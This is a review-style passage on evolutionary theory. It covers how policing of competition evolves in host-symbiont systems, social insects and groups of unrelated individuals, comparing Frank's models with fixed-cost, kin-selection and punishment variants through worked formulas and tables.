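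A host that suppresses competition among its symbionts bears the whole burden itself. If its health improves at once, it also gets the benefit, and there are no free riders. This happens when the competition directly damages the host. For example, some symbionts move through the host's body to reach places where they can enter its offspring, and this movement may disrupt the host's development. A host that stops them develops better straight away.

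A host might instead make competition useless, for instance by choosing at random which symbionts it passes on. Symbionts that waste less on competing would then spread over many generations. But the host's current symbionts would remain just as competitive, so the host would gain nothing from the resources it used for control. By the time milder symbionts evolved, they would also live in other hosts, including those without such control. Frank credited this point to Rolf Hoekstra, who made it in 1987 about the inheritance of mitochondria and similar elements. Such control could still spread if related hosts shared symbionts for long enough and competed as a group against other hosts.

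Frank (1996), in *Host-symbiont conflict over the mixing of symbiotic lineages*, applied Hoekstra's point to hosts that keep unrelated symbionts apart. Less mixing would often make symbionts less harmful and benefit the host population, but a gene that reduces mixing spreads only if its carriers have less harmful symbionts themselves. The same reasoning applies to hosts that divide their symbionts into a reproductive line and a line that never leaves the body. *Host control of symbiont transmission* (Frank, 1996) noted that this division seems to have evolved repeatedly, and argued that it should evolve only in response to particular kinds of competition, such as competition that disrupts development.

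Patel and West (2022), in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis*, proposed a reason why hosts might often benefit at once from making their bacteria more closely related. Some bacteria make more toxin when they detect competing strains, and both making the toxin and being killed by it slow their growth. When the bacteria are more closely related, they stop much of this fighting immediately, without having to evolve.

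In their model, a host invests g in control, which raises relatedness among its symbionts from an initial value s to s + g(1 − s). In the simplest case, the host's fitness is this relatedness multiplied by 1 − g. If s is 0.1, the best investment is about 0.44, which raises relatedness to 0.5 and the host's fitness from 0.1 to about 0.28. If s is 0.5 or more, the host does best to invest nothing.

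Patel and West also simulated 500 hosts with two bacteria each, in which the bacteria set their toxin production at one minus their relatedness. Hosts evolved control when it reduced their own fitness only slightly and when few bacteria would otherwise have passed from mother to offspring. They nearly always evolved either almost complete control or almost none. This result assumes that bacteria fight less as relatedness rises. Patel and West noted that earlier theory predicts the most toxin at intermediate relatedness. If so, a host that starts with very mixed bacteria could provoke more fighting by making them slightly more related.

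One well-documented case of control involves *Wolbachia*, bacteria that insects inherit from their mothers. As Ågren and colleagues describe, *Wolbachia* kills the male eggs of the great eggfly, a butterfly, and can reduce males to a few per cent of the population. A butterfly gene that keeps males alive can spread within a few generations. A mother with this gene has sons that survive, so the benefit is immediate, as Frank's argument requires. In *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, Sharp and Foster (2022) use new theory and data to argue more broadly that the beneficial microbes of humans and many other species remain beneficial only where the host can suppress those that stop cooperating.

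## Does low relatedness always favour policing?

Frank's condition for policing to invade, r < 1 − c, sets no lower limit on relatedness. With a policing cost of 0.1, policing spreads in groups of ten, a thousand or a million unrelated individuals. This result depends on an assumption that El Mouden and colleagues questioned, that policing costs an individual less when its group produces less.

### A cost that does not shrink

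The simplest way to remove this discount is to subtract the cost directly from fitness:

w = [A + (1 − A) × z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A) × Z] − ca

In an unpoliced population, a mutant that polices slightly still gains r(1 − r) per unit invested, but it now pays c, so policing invades when

r(1 − r) > c

In Frank's model, policing lowers the mutant's fitness by only cr, so r cancels from both sides of r(1 − r) > cr and leaves 1 − r > c. If policing instead lowers fitness by a fixed amount, r does not cancel. The benefit, r(1 − r), is greatest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero as r approaches 0 or 1. It is small at high r because close relatives compete little, and at low r because a single member of a large group of strangers can suppress hardly any of the competition.

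| Policing cost (c) | Frank's cost: policing invades when r is | Fixed cost: policing invades when r is | Fixed cost: largest group of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 0.99 | between 0.01 and 0.99 | 98 |
| 0.05 | below 0.95 | between 0.05 and 0.95 | 18 |
| 0.1 | below 0.9 | between 0.11 and 0.89 | 8 |
| 0.2 | below 0.8 | between 0.28 and 0.72 | 3 |
| 0.25 | below 0.75 | never | none |

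El Mouden and colleagues also found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. The numbers here come from the simple formula above, and the limits would shift somewhat if the fixed cost were written differently.

The upper limits in the table are close to Frank's, because groups of close relatives are productive even without police, so his discount on the cost of policing is small there. The lower limits are new. Among ten strangers, a mutant that polices fully at a cost of 0.1 raises the group's productivity from 0.1 to 0.19 but has a fitness of only 0.09, slightly less than its rivals. With Frank's cost, its fitness would be 0.171. Among a hundred strangers, the mutant's share is worth about 0.02 and its policing costs 0.1, so it would leave no descendants unless it could make up the difference elsewhere.

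Selection now favours small and large mutations under the same condition. A mutant that invests x has a fitness of r + x[r(1 − r) − c], so a larger investment only scales up the gain or loss. In Frank's model, starting with small investments helps policing evolve when c is large, but here it makes no difference.

Real costs probably lie between these two versions. An animal that stops a fight may lose some grazing time, which is worth little on a bare pasture, and also burn some energy, which it needs in any case. Suppose that a part h of the cost is fixed and the rest shrinks with the group's output. Policing then invades when

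r(1 − r) > c × [h + (1 − h) × r]

If c is 0.1 and a tenth of it is fixed, policing invades only in groups of up to about 90 strangers. If a hundredth is fixed, the limit is about 900. Any fixed part sets a maximum size for groups of strangers, because the right side stays above zero as r and the left side approach zero. Frank's result for very large groups therefore holds only if the whole cost shrinks in proportion to output. In small groups, it still holds with a moderate fixed part.

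### Persisting without being able to invade

A fixed cost also separates the conditions for invasion and persistence. Once some policing exists, members evolve to compete harder, as they do in Frank's model. With the fixed cost, their stable competitiveness is

z = (1 − r)/[1 − A(1 − r)]

which rises from 1 − r when nobody polices to (1 − r)/r as policing nears completion. A member that polices a little more gains rz per unit and pays c. The more the others police, the more competitive everyone becomes, and the more each additional unit of policing saves. The net gain per unit starts at r(1 − r) − c and rises to 1 − r − c.

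At costs between these values, policing cannot invade but persists once it is common. With c at 0.1, policing among ten strangers disappears if the average investment in it starts below about 0.11 and rises towards completion if it starts above. This threshold is 0.55 for twenty strangers and 0.91 for a hundred.

In Frank's model, policing invades in exactly the populations where full policing would raise average fitness. If policing has a fixed cost, it can fail to invade even where it would raise average fitness. In a group of a hundred unrelated individuals, for example, full policing by everyone would raise each member's fitness from 0.01 to 0.9, but no single mutant gains by starting to police. El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing persists more readily than it invades in models that include competition among relatives.

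A population's history can therefore matter, because policing might begin while groups are small, or while a method that uses few resources is available, and remain after groups have grown or the method has come to use more. The formula allows this only if the change is slow enough for competitiveness to keep up, because free riding is unprofitable in a large policed group only when it would let fierce competition break out. If a group of eight strangers with full policing and a competitiveness of 7 suddenly grew to a hundred, each member would save 0.1 per unit of policing it withheld and lose only 0.07 to the competition it let through, so policing would start to decline.

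### When policing recovers only part of the loss

El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing also fails to evolve when suppressed competition still does some damage. For example, breaking up a fight does not restore the energy the fighters have already spent.

A small change to Frank's formula suggests why. Let s be the fraction of the damage that full policing prevents, so that group productivity is 1 − (1 − sA) × Z. The police still divide whatever they control equally, and policing still multiplies output by 1 − ca, so its cost shrinks as output does. Even in a fully policed group, competition destroys (1 − s) × Z of the output. A member that competes harder gains nothing, because the police share everything equally, but it still bears a fraction r of the damage. Selection therefore lowers competitiveness. The police then have less to suppress, so members that police less do better,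 until enough competition escapes control for competing to be advantageous again.

The table shows where policing and competitiveness settle among ten strangers with a policing cost of 0.1.

| Damage that policing prevents (s) | Policing (a) | Competitiveness (z) | Group productivity | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 90 per cent | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 50 per cent | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
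| 20 per cent | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If policing prevents nearly all of the damage instead of all of it, members police almost as much but are far less competitive. If it prevents half, members still police heavily, but their groups produce less than half of what they could. Policing invades when s(1 − r) is greater than c, so in this example it can't start if it prevents less than about 11 per cent of the damage.

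Imperfect recovery alone is therefore a milder problem for Frank's theory than a fixed cost, because it doesn't stop policing from evolving in large groups of strangers. But the two problems add up. With a fixed cost, policing invades when s × r(1 − r) exceeds c, so if policing prevents only half the damage (s = 0.5), it can't invade at any relatedness once c reaches 0.125.

### Full and half siblings

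Brandvain and Wade kept Frank's fitness formula, including his shrinking cost, but asked how relatedness affects the spread of a gene for policing. In their model, young siblings compete where they grow up for resources such as food from their mother, then leave, mix with the rest of a large population and mate at random. A gene with two variants determines how much each individual polices, and each copy of the policing variant adds the same amount. Brandvain and Wade listed every kind of family that mating can produce, calculated how the variants' frequencies change within each kind, and then added the effect of some families producing more surviving offspring than others.

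Within families, the policing variant always loses if policing has a cost. Among families, it gains when competition is strong enough relative to the cost, because families with more police waste less. The table shows the strength of selection within and among families, measured as fitness gained or lost per unit of policing. It uses a competitiveness of 0.8 and a policing cost of 0.2, the values Brandvain and Wade used in an example. The numbers are calculated from their formulas for a rare variant with a small effect.

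| Selection on policing | Full siblings (r = 0.5) | Half siblings (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Within families | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Among families | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| Total | +0.36 | +0.16 |

The difference comes from how genetic variation in policing is distributed. The fraction that lies among families equals the relatedness within them, which is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half siblings. The rest lies between siblings in the same family. Selection among families is therefore twice as strong for full siblings, and selection within families has less variation to act on.

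When competitiveness is the same, closer relatives should police more. If competitiveness is fixed at 0.5 and the cost of policing is 0.2, Brandvain and Wade's formulas give a stable policing level of 1 for full siblings and 0.2 for half siblings. Low relatedness favours policing only indirectly, by making members compete harder. Brandvain and Wade thought biologists had confused the two effects by comparing populations in which both traits had already reached their stable levels.

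This also helps to explain why the form of the cost matters so much. Competitiveness in an unpoliced group cannot exceed 1. When the number of strangers in a group rises from ten to a hundred, competitiveness rises only from 0.9 to 0.99, while one member's effect on the group's average investment falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The extra competition is far too small to offset this fall. In Frank's formula, the cost of policing offsets it by also falling to a tenth.

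If a mother mates with several males, her offspring are more closely related through the genes they received from her than through those from their fathers. In some species, a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, which is called genomic imprinting. Brandvain and Wade used the separate roles of competing and policing to predict that, when both conditions hold, genes from the father should favour harder competition among siblings and genes from the mother should favour more policing in response. One animal could thus carry genes for both, each suited to the relatedness through the parent it came from.

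### Mixtures of police and free riders

The explicit genetics also allows populations in which some individuals police and others don't. For half siblings with a competitiveness of 0.5 and a policing cost of 0.2, the stable average investment is 0.2. Suppose the gene has only two variants, one for no policing and one for strong policing. The policing variant spreads while average investment is below roughly 0.2 and declines above that level, so the population keeps both police and free riders. Brandvain and Wade cited Brandvain's unpublished work for this result, but they published the corresponding calculation for a mixture of stronger and weaker competitors.

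A new variant closer to the stable level can displace such a mixture. But when competitiveness also evolves, some mutations move the population away from Frank's solution. This is one reason Brandvain and Wade expected the population to approach that solution so slowly, though they did not simulate the process.

### Is policing an alternative to kin selection?

In his 2003 review, Frank wrote that the repression of competition "joins kin selection as the second major force" behind the evolution of cooperation. Brandvain and Wade disagreed that these are separate forces, because in their model policing spreads by the same process as any other sacrifice for a family. They also considered policing with no cost, which other biologists had described as a case without kin selection. In that case, selection within families disappears, and policing spreads only because families with more police do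 better.

They are right about families, the only groups in their model. In groups of strangers, members share no recent ancestry, so an individual benefits from its own policing only because it belongs to the group itself. One can still describe this as selection among groups, but kinship has no part in it. Ågren and colleagues took a position in between. They treated policing as a trait that needs its own explanation, either a direct benefit to the individual or a benefit to its relatives. But they pointed out that the usual account of cooperation by kin selection doesn't include policing, so biologists can still test whether that kind of kin selection or policing matters more in a given species.

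### Six other models

Ågren and colleagues knew of the objection that Frank's assumptions made policing especially likely to evolve. They wrote six models, each fitted to a particular kind of cooperation, rather than looking for a better general formula. The models covered replicating molecules in an early cell, bacteria living inside cells that fuse, the cells of a simple animal, members of an animal group, squid with luminous bacteria, and flowers with their pollinators. They call policing "enforcement" and use the word broadly enough to include a flower growing thicker petals against thieves. In every model, selfish behaviour evolved when policing was impossible, and policing evolved when they allowed it. They varied the cost from 0 to 1 in each case and found policing over a wide range. High costs were the main obstacle, either preventing policing or making it less effective.

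This is good evidence that policing does not depend on the details of Frank's formula. It is weaker evidence about fixed costs in groups of strangers, because in several of these models a single individual does all the policing and gets the whole benefit.

The bobtail squid, for example, keeps glowing bacteria in a special organ, and their light hides its shadow from predators at night. In the model, a bacterium loses 0.25 of its fitness by producing light, and dark mutants avoid this loss. A fully dark squid has a 0.75 risk of being eaten, along with its bacteria. When relatedness among the bacteria is 0.1, dark ones bear damage of only 0.075, less than the 0.25 they save, so they spread. The squid can harm dark bacteria at a fixed loss to its own fitness. If all its bacteria are dark, harming them benefits the squid whenever that loss is below 0.75, whatever the relatedness of the bacteria.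 Dark bacteria decline once the squid's investment in policing passes about 0.19, which reduces the benefit of policing. Ågren and colleagues found that the two traits can then oscillate, although dark bacteria that keep arriving from the sea may prevent this.

Policing also evolves in the model of fusing cells, even though it reduces fitness by a fixed amount. When two cells fuse, bacteria from one may kill those from the other and so double their chance of being passed on. Killers spread if the fight reduces the fused cell's fitness by less than half. But a fused cell with killers from both sides almost never survives, so their spread brings the population close to collapse. A gene in the cell's nucleus can prevent the fight by destroying the DNA of the bacteria from one side. In simulations, Ågren and colleagues found that this gene spread as long as the fitness loss from policing was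 below 1. As in Frank's model, policing is favoured because the population does so badly without it. Here it is favoured despite the fixed loss because one gene prevents the whole fight, whereas a member of a group of a hundred strangers prevents only a hundredth of the competition with the same effort.

The model of an animal group is closer to Frank's, and it keeps his shrinking cost. It has two new features. Individuals don't police themselves, and a punished animal loses fitness, by an amount p per unit of competition and policing. From the equations of Ågren and colleagues, policing invades when

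c < 1 − r* × [1 + p(1 − r)]

where r* is the ordinary relatedness between two different members. Among ten half siblings with p = 1, the limit on c is 0.58, compared with 0.675 in Frank's model, because the police hurt their own relatives. Among ten strangers r* is zero and the limit is 1, slightly higher than Frank's 0.9, since the police now keep the fruits of their own competition. If the cost were fixed, however, this limit would fall from 1 to 0.1.

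The replicating molecules pay for policing in yet another way. Each molecule can attract a catalyst that gives it an extra copy at the others' expense, or it can hold on to the catalyst without copying itself, which stops others from using it. A molecule that polices therefore loses some of its own ability to compete. Its neighbours lose some as well if they police, so what matters is how much it loses compared with them. As policing becomes complete, there is nothing left to compete for, and the handicap disappears. Ågren and colleagues found that policing invades at any cost below 1, whatever the relatedness, and then goes on to suppress all competition. (Among exact copies there is no competition to suppress, so selection neither favours nor opposes it.)

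The table compares the highest cost at which policing invades groups of strangers with each of these forms of payment.

| What an individual gives up to police | Policing invades when | Limit on c, 10 strangers | Limit on c, 100 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraction of its share of the output | c < 1 − r | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| A fixed amount of fitness | c < r(1 − r) | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Some of its ability to compete | c < 1 | 1 | 1 |

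Low relatedness favours policing in one case, hinders it in another and makes no difference in the third, even though policing protects the group's output equally well in all three. Predicting whether an animal or microbe will police therefore requires knowing both what it gives up to do so and how much. Ågren and colleagues suggested that a species may go through several kinds of policing over time before reaching one that requires little sacrifice, and that this is easier where one party is much more powerful than the others. If so, a species could still evolve one kind of policing even if another would require a large sacrifice.

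In a version of the molecular model where policing still divides the benefits more equally but no longer protects the cell's output, policing could spread only if relatedness were greater than 1, which is impossible.

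## Can policing evolve when it brings the group no immediate gain?

In most of the models so far, policing spreads because it immediately protects the group's output, and individuals that police get part of what they save. Policing that saves nothing at first can still evolve if it leads the group to rear offspring more closely related to the police, or if it improves the group later, while the police or their relatives still belong to it.

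### Eating another worker's eggs

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a male has a mother but no father. Workers are female, and in most species they have lost the ability to mate, but they can still lay unfertilised eggs. If a colony has food for a fixed number of males, each worker's son it rears replaces one of the queen's sons. A worker that eats another worker's egg therefore exchanges one male for another, without increasing the number the colony rears.

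Whether this helps the worker's genes spread depends on which male is more likely to share them. Any gene in one of the queen's sons came from the queen, who has two copies of each gene and passes one to each daughter, so the worker carries the same copy with probability 1/2.

A gene in another worker's son is equally likely to be the copy his mother got from the queen or the copy she got from her own father. If it came from the queen, the worker carries it with probability 1/2, which contributes 1/4 to her relatedness to him. If it came from his mother's father, the worker carries it if she has the same father, because a male has only one copy of each gene and passes it to all his daughters. With m mates that father equal numbers of workers, she shares that father with probability 1/m, which contributes 1/(2m). The worker's relatedness is therefore 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2m)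 to other workers' sons. Selection favours policing when she is more closely related to the queen's sons, which means when m is greater than 2.

| Queen's effective number of mates (m) | Relatedness to queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Relatedness to own sons | Selection on policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Against |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | In favour |

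(Many papers print half of these values, because they also weight males by their smaller contribution to later generations. The comparison comes out the same.)

The effective number of mates, m, can be much lower than the actual number. 1/m is defined as the probability that two workers have the same father. If a queen has three mates, and one fathers 80 per cent of her daughters and the others 10 per cent each, this probability is 0.66 and m is about 1.5.

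According to *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016), Christopher Starr proposed this comparison in 1984. Two studies, the second by Ratnieks in 1988, then derived the rule from population genetics. A worker's average relatedness to the other workers is also 1/4 + 1/(2m), so the rule is equivalent to saying that policing spreads when workers are related to each other by less than one half. Low relatedness favours policing here, as in Frank's 1995 model, but for a different reason. Here it makes other workers' sons less valuable to the worker, whereas in Frank's model it made the group unproductive.

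Frank's 2003 review covers this case and allows for exchanges that are not one for one. If eating ten worker-laid eggs lets the colony rear only nine more of the queen's sons, policing spreads only if 0.9 × 1/2 exceeds a worker's relatedness to the lost males, which requires the queen's number of mates, m, to be greater than 2.5. If it lets the colony rear only five more, policing doesn't spread at any number of mates. In the same model, selection always favours workers laying eggs, since a worker's own sons are her closest relatives and laying has no other cost. Where policing spreads, each worker therefore does best by laying eggs herself and eating those of other workers.

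A queen's relatedness is 1 to her own sons and 1/2 to her daughters' sons, so she gains by eating worker-laid eggs however often she has mated, as long as doing so barely reduces her own reproduction. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, note that the species in which queens do this have small colonies, probably because a queen cannot watch thousands of workers.

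### Small changes in colony output

The rule assumes that policing has no effect on how many new queens and males a colony produces. Olejarz and colleagues dropped this assumption and followed a rare gene for policing through each kind of colony that can contain it.

If the queen carries one copy of the gene, half of her daughters police. Half of her sons inherit the gene, compared with a quarter of the workers' sons, so policing makes the gene more common among the males. If one of her mates carries it, only his daughters police, and they make up 1/m of the workers. The queen's sons inherit nothing from him, so his daughters destroy the only males that could carry the gene. When policing has no effect on output, the gene gains overall if half the workers remove more eggs than 1/m of them would. This happens when m is greater than 2, which confirms the rule.

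Even a tiny effect on output can reverse this result. Suppose that 99 per cent of the males are the queen's sons when half the workers police, and 100 per cent when all of them do. If the queen mates once, policing then invades if it raises colony output by 0.1 per cent when half the workers police and by 0.31 per cent when all do. If she mates with three males and policing is similarly effective, a loss of about 0.2 per cent is enough to prevent it from invading. If she mates with two, policing invades with any gain in output but not with any loss.

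These percentages are small because the police in the examples are very effective. When half the workers already remove nearly all the worker-laid eggs, the other half can hardly change the males' parentage, so even a small change in output can outweigh their effect on it. If policing by half the workers left a quarter of the males as workers' sons, and output rose in step with the number of police, policing would need to raise output by about 7 per cent to invade under single mating.

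For mutations with small effects, the condition that Olejarz and colleagues derived gives the change in colony output that would offset a given rise in the share of males that are the queen's sons. Suppose that share is half, and slightly more policing raises it by one percentage point. With a single mate, policing increases only if output rises by more than 0.14 per cent. With ten mates, it increases even if output falls, as long as the loss is below 0.24 per cent. The rule about two mates therefore still predicts whether relatedness favours policing, but a change in output can outweigh relatedness. How large that change must be depends on how many eggs the police remove.

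Policing probably has some effect on the colony's output. It takes time, and workers may eat some of the queen's eggs by mistake, but the eggs they eat are food, and some biologists think that worker-laid eggs are less likely to survive anyway. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists accepted relatedness as the explanation for worker policing while largely ignoring the harm that worker reproduction does to the colony. Losses from policing might also explain why workers in some colonies reproduce even though relatedness favors policing. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports that in one colony, whose queen had about 3.5 effective mates, workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. However, workers in such a large, scattered nest may simply have gone unpoliced.

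Colony output may also fall when a few workers police but rise when all of them do, for instance if potential layers stop trying once they meet enough police. Policing can then invade under single mating but not under double mating, the opposite of what we would expect from relatedness. If a queen mates once and her mate carries the gene, all her workers inherit it and police, so the colony avoids the loss from partial policing. If she mates twice, a rare gene makes at most half of her workers police.

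Olejarz and colleagues used these results to argue against the inclusive fitness method of adding up an act's effects on relatives. They objected that the effects of many workers on output and parentage do not divide neatly into separate contributions from each worker. But the two approaches agree for mutations with small effects. Adding up the colony's new queens and males, each weighted by its relatedness to the worker and its expected contribution to later generations, gives exactly the exchange rate above. The disagreement matters more for mutations with large effects, which can carry a colony past a dip in output. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* responds to the group's related model of worker sterility with an inclusive fitness analysis that counts lost output as harm workers do to their own relatives.

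### Removing males before they are fed

Conflict over the sex ratio is a more specific reason for policing when the queen mates only once. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, but her workers are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, so they favour rearing more females than the queen does. In several ant species, workers kill some of the male larvae and feed the remains to the rest of the brood. They seem unable to tell the sex of the queen's eggs, so they have to wait until the males are larvae and have already used up food.

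Worker-laid eggs, however, are always male. Foster and Ratnieks (2001), in *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*, pointed out that eating these eggs removes males before the colony has fed them. In their main example, workers lay half the eggs and the queen's eggs are half female. If the queen has mated once and there is no policing in the population, the formulas imply that workers do best when 60 per cent of the brood is female. In a colony without policing, three quarters of the eggs are male, and workers have to kill males amounting to 58 per cent of the brood to reach that share. In a colony with policing, half of the remaining eggs are male, and workers have to kill males amounting to only 17 per cent of the remaining brood.

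Policing still makes the brood worth 10 per cent less to the workers, because it replaces nephews with less closely related brothers. But if killing a larva wastes 23 per cent of the food it has received, a colony that polices rears 11 per cent more brood, which just offsets this loss. If more food is wasted, policing spreads however few mates the queen has. If only 10 per cent is wasted, the queen needs about 1.5 effective mates for policing to spread, and if none is wasted, the original rule applies.

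Foster and Ratnieks thought a waste of more than 20 per cent was realistic, because carnivorous insects turn only about 45 per cent of the energy they eat into new tissue. They left out any cost of policing itself and assumed that all colonies rear the same ratio of females to males. In some species, colonies whose queen has mated once specialise in females and others in males. Foster and Ratnieks expected the effect to hold in those species too, but under narrower conditions.

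### How many workers lay

A worker that lays eggs usually does little other work, so laying lowers the colony's output. Wenseleers and colleagues asked what proportion of workers should lay without policing, and how much policing would stop them.

A colony that has lost its queen can rear only workers' sons. Laying is then like grazing on a common pasture, and if colony output falls linearly as more workers lay, the stable proportion of layers is 1 − r, the same as the stable competitiveness in Frank's basic model. If the queen is present and the colony is large, the proportion falls to (1 − r)/(1 + r), because idle layers also reduce the number of new queens the colony rears, and a worker cannot replace those queens with her own offspring.

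The table gives these proportions, where r is the workers' relatedness to each other, rounded. The last two columns give the share of worker-laid eggs the colony must destroy so that no worker gains by laying, if the queen lays male eggs ten times as fast as a laying worker.

| Effective mates | Relatedness among workers | Layers, no queen | Layers, queen but no policing | Eggs police must destroy, 200 workers | Eggs police must destroy, 2,000 workers |
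|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 14% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 85% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 70% | 54% | 89% | 98.9% |

Policing therefore discourages laying, whereas in Frank's first formula it made members compete harder because the police removed the damage along with the reward. Eating an egg takes away the layer's reward but does not bring back the work she failed to do, so a worker whose eggs are likely to be eaten does better by working. In a large colony, one idle worker does little harm, so the police must catch nearly every egg to deter laying. Honeybees seem to come close, since only about 2 per cent of worker-laid eggs survive until hatching.

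Worker policing may eventually benefit the group, because a colony gets more work done when fewer workers lay eggs. The model by Wenseleers and colleagues doesn't show whether this gain helps policing evolve, because it treats the level of policing as fixed. The colony benefits immediately if individual workers notice the policing and stop laying, but Olejarz and colleagues thought it unlikely that workers adjust within their lifetimes. If laying declines only through evolution over many generations, the gain comes too late to help a new policing gene spread.

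### Why punishers lose to cooperators

Second-order free riders also gain from policing that benefits the group later. Theorists often study this problem with a public goods game, in which players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool. Suppose five players can each contribute 1 unit, and the pool triples before it is split equally among all five. A punisher contributes, then gives up 0.2 units for each player who didn't, to reduce that player's payoff by 0.5 units.

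If three players pay in and punish, one only pays in, and one does neither, each gets 2.4 from the pool. The defector loses 1.5 in fines and ends with 0.9. Each punisher ends with 1.2, and the player that pays in without punishing ends with 1.4, the most in the group. If players copy whoever does best, punishers become rarer. When only one punisher is left, the defector ends with 1.9 and again does better than the cooperators.

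When everyone cooperates, punishers have nobody to fine, so they do as well as other cooperators but no better. Their numbers can then drift down until defectors return. Theorists are still trying to solve this problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025) finds that it can be partly solved, under certain conditions, if the players' state feeds back on the game. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) examines a similar idea in finite populations, where the return on contributions depends on how common each strategy is.

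### Ostracism

In a simple model from Frank's 2003 review, a punisher receives the delayed benefit because its group stays together. In the first period, each member acts selfishly with probability z and cooperatively otherwise. The group's output is 1 − Z, where Z is the average of z, and cooperating reduces a member's fitness by a fraction d. (In the earlier formulas, d applied to competing instead.) Cooperators can also try to expel selfish members, which reduces their own fitness more as their investment a and the number of selfish members increase.

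The probability that a selfish member is gone by the second period is X = (1 − Z) × A, where A is the cooperators' average investment in policing. The remaining members behave as they did before, so output in the second period is F = 1 − (1 − X) × Z. The weight K describes how much the second period counts relative to the first. An individual's fitness is

w = z × [(1 − Z) + K(1 − X)F] + (1 − z) × (1 − d) × [(1 − Z)(1 − caZ) + KF]

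The first half is what the individual gets when it acts selfishly. It gets a share of the first period's output and, if the group doesn't expel it, a share of the second period's as well. The second half is what it gets when it cooperates. It loses d throughout and also loses caZ of its first-period share to policing, but it always stays in the group for the second period.

Without policing, selfishness settles at z = 1 − r/[d(1 + r)], or at zero if r is greater than d(1 + r). Frank found that policing then invades when

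c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

Suppose that each group contains ten strangers, so r is 0.1, that cooperating halves a member's fitness (d = 0.5) and that both periods count equally (K = 1). Members act selfishly with a probability of 0.82, and policing invades if c is below 0.8. If c is 0.4, a mutant that polices fully has a fitness of 0.336, compared with 0.331 for members of groups without police. Its neighbours have a fitness of 0.341, because they benefit equally from the second period without losing fitness by policing. The mutant is therefore less fit than its neighbours but fitter than most of the population, as in the shared-pasture model. If there were no second period, K would be zero and policing could not invade at any value of c.

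Policing also invades more easily when cooperating costs more, because members then cooperate less and the group gains more by expelling selfish members. If cooperating cost the ten strangers only 0.2 instead of 0.5, their selfishness without police would drop from 0.82 to 0.55, and the limit on c would drop from 0.8 to 0.125.

The table shows how relatedness affects the limit when d is 0.5 and K is 1. The last column gives the limit if policing instead reduces a cooperator's payoff by a fixed amount, caZ, no matter how little the group produces.

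| Relatedness (r) | Selfishness without policing | Limit on c, Frank's model | Limit on c, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

In Frank's version, low relatedness still helps policing evolve, for the same reasons as in his 1995 model. Unpoliced groups of strangers produce very little, and the cost of policing shrinks with the first period's output. If the cost is fixed instead, policing again invades most easily at intermediate relatedness and hardly at all in large groups of strangers.

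At high relatedness, policing fails in both versions, even though some selfishness remains. The groups are already fairly productive, so expulsion improves them less. Relatives who share the policing trait also expel one another for acting selfishly. Once r reaches d, the loss from these expulsions is so large that policing would not spread even if it did not itself reduce an individual's fitness.

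### The cooperation that punishers receive

Ostracism is only one way punishment can bring a later benefit. In *Cooperation and Punishment, Especially in Humans* (2004), the evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West looked for a general condition and found that costly punishment evolves only if individuals that punish more also receive more cooperation. In their model, higher relatedness directly selects against punishment because the individuals harmed are then more closely related to the punisher, whereas earlier work had suggested that relatedness was crucial for punishment to evolve.

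Suppose that a neighbour's help is worth 5 units and that an individual loses 1 unit by punishing a neighbour who refuses to help. If neighbours help everyone half the time, a punisher loses 0.5 units per encounter on average and receives no more help than a non-punisher. If neighbours help known punishers 70 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent, a punisher gains an average of 1 extra unit per encounter from the additional help and loses only 0.3 by punishing.

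In this example, the difference arises because neighbours adjust their behaviour to whoever they meet, which Gardner and West considered a likely source of the correlation. This adjustment needs no kinship, but neighbours must recognise punishers or at least remember how an individual has treated them. In Frank's ostracism model, members don't need to recognise punishers, because punishers receive more cooperation by staying in the groups they have improved. Second-order free riders in the same group receive just as much, so the punishers' advantage comes entirely from the difference between groups. That advantage depends on how much one member can change its group, so it is small in large groups of strangers.

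## How do group size and movement between groups change the result?

A single member has little effect on a large group of strangers, yet in Frank's 1995 model policing invades most easily there. In randomly formed groups, relatedness is 1/N, where N is the number of members, so Frank's condition r < 1 − c becomes

N > 1/(1 − c)

This sets a minimum group size but no maximum. If policing instead costs a fixed amount of fitness, the condition r(1 − r) > c becomes

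(N − 1)/N² > c

which sets a maximum.

| Policing cost (c) | Frank's cost: group sizes in which policing invades | Fixed cost: group sizes in which policing invades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 or more | 2 to 98 |
| 0.1 | 2 or more | 2 to 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 or more | none |
| 0.9 | 11 or more | none |

The fixed-cost limit exists because a member that polices gets back only 1/N of what it saves the group. If policing costs 0.1 per unit invested, it is worthwhile in an unpoliced group of eight unrelated members but not in a group of nine. In the group of eight, each member has a competitiveness of 7/8. When one member invests a unit in policing, the group's average investment rises by 1/8, which saves each member 7/8 × 1/8 = 7/64, or about 0.109. This is slightly more than the 0.1 that the policing member loses. In the group of nine, the saving is 8/81, or about 0.099, which is slightly less than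 0.1.

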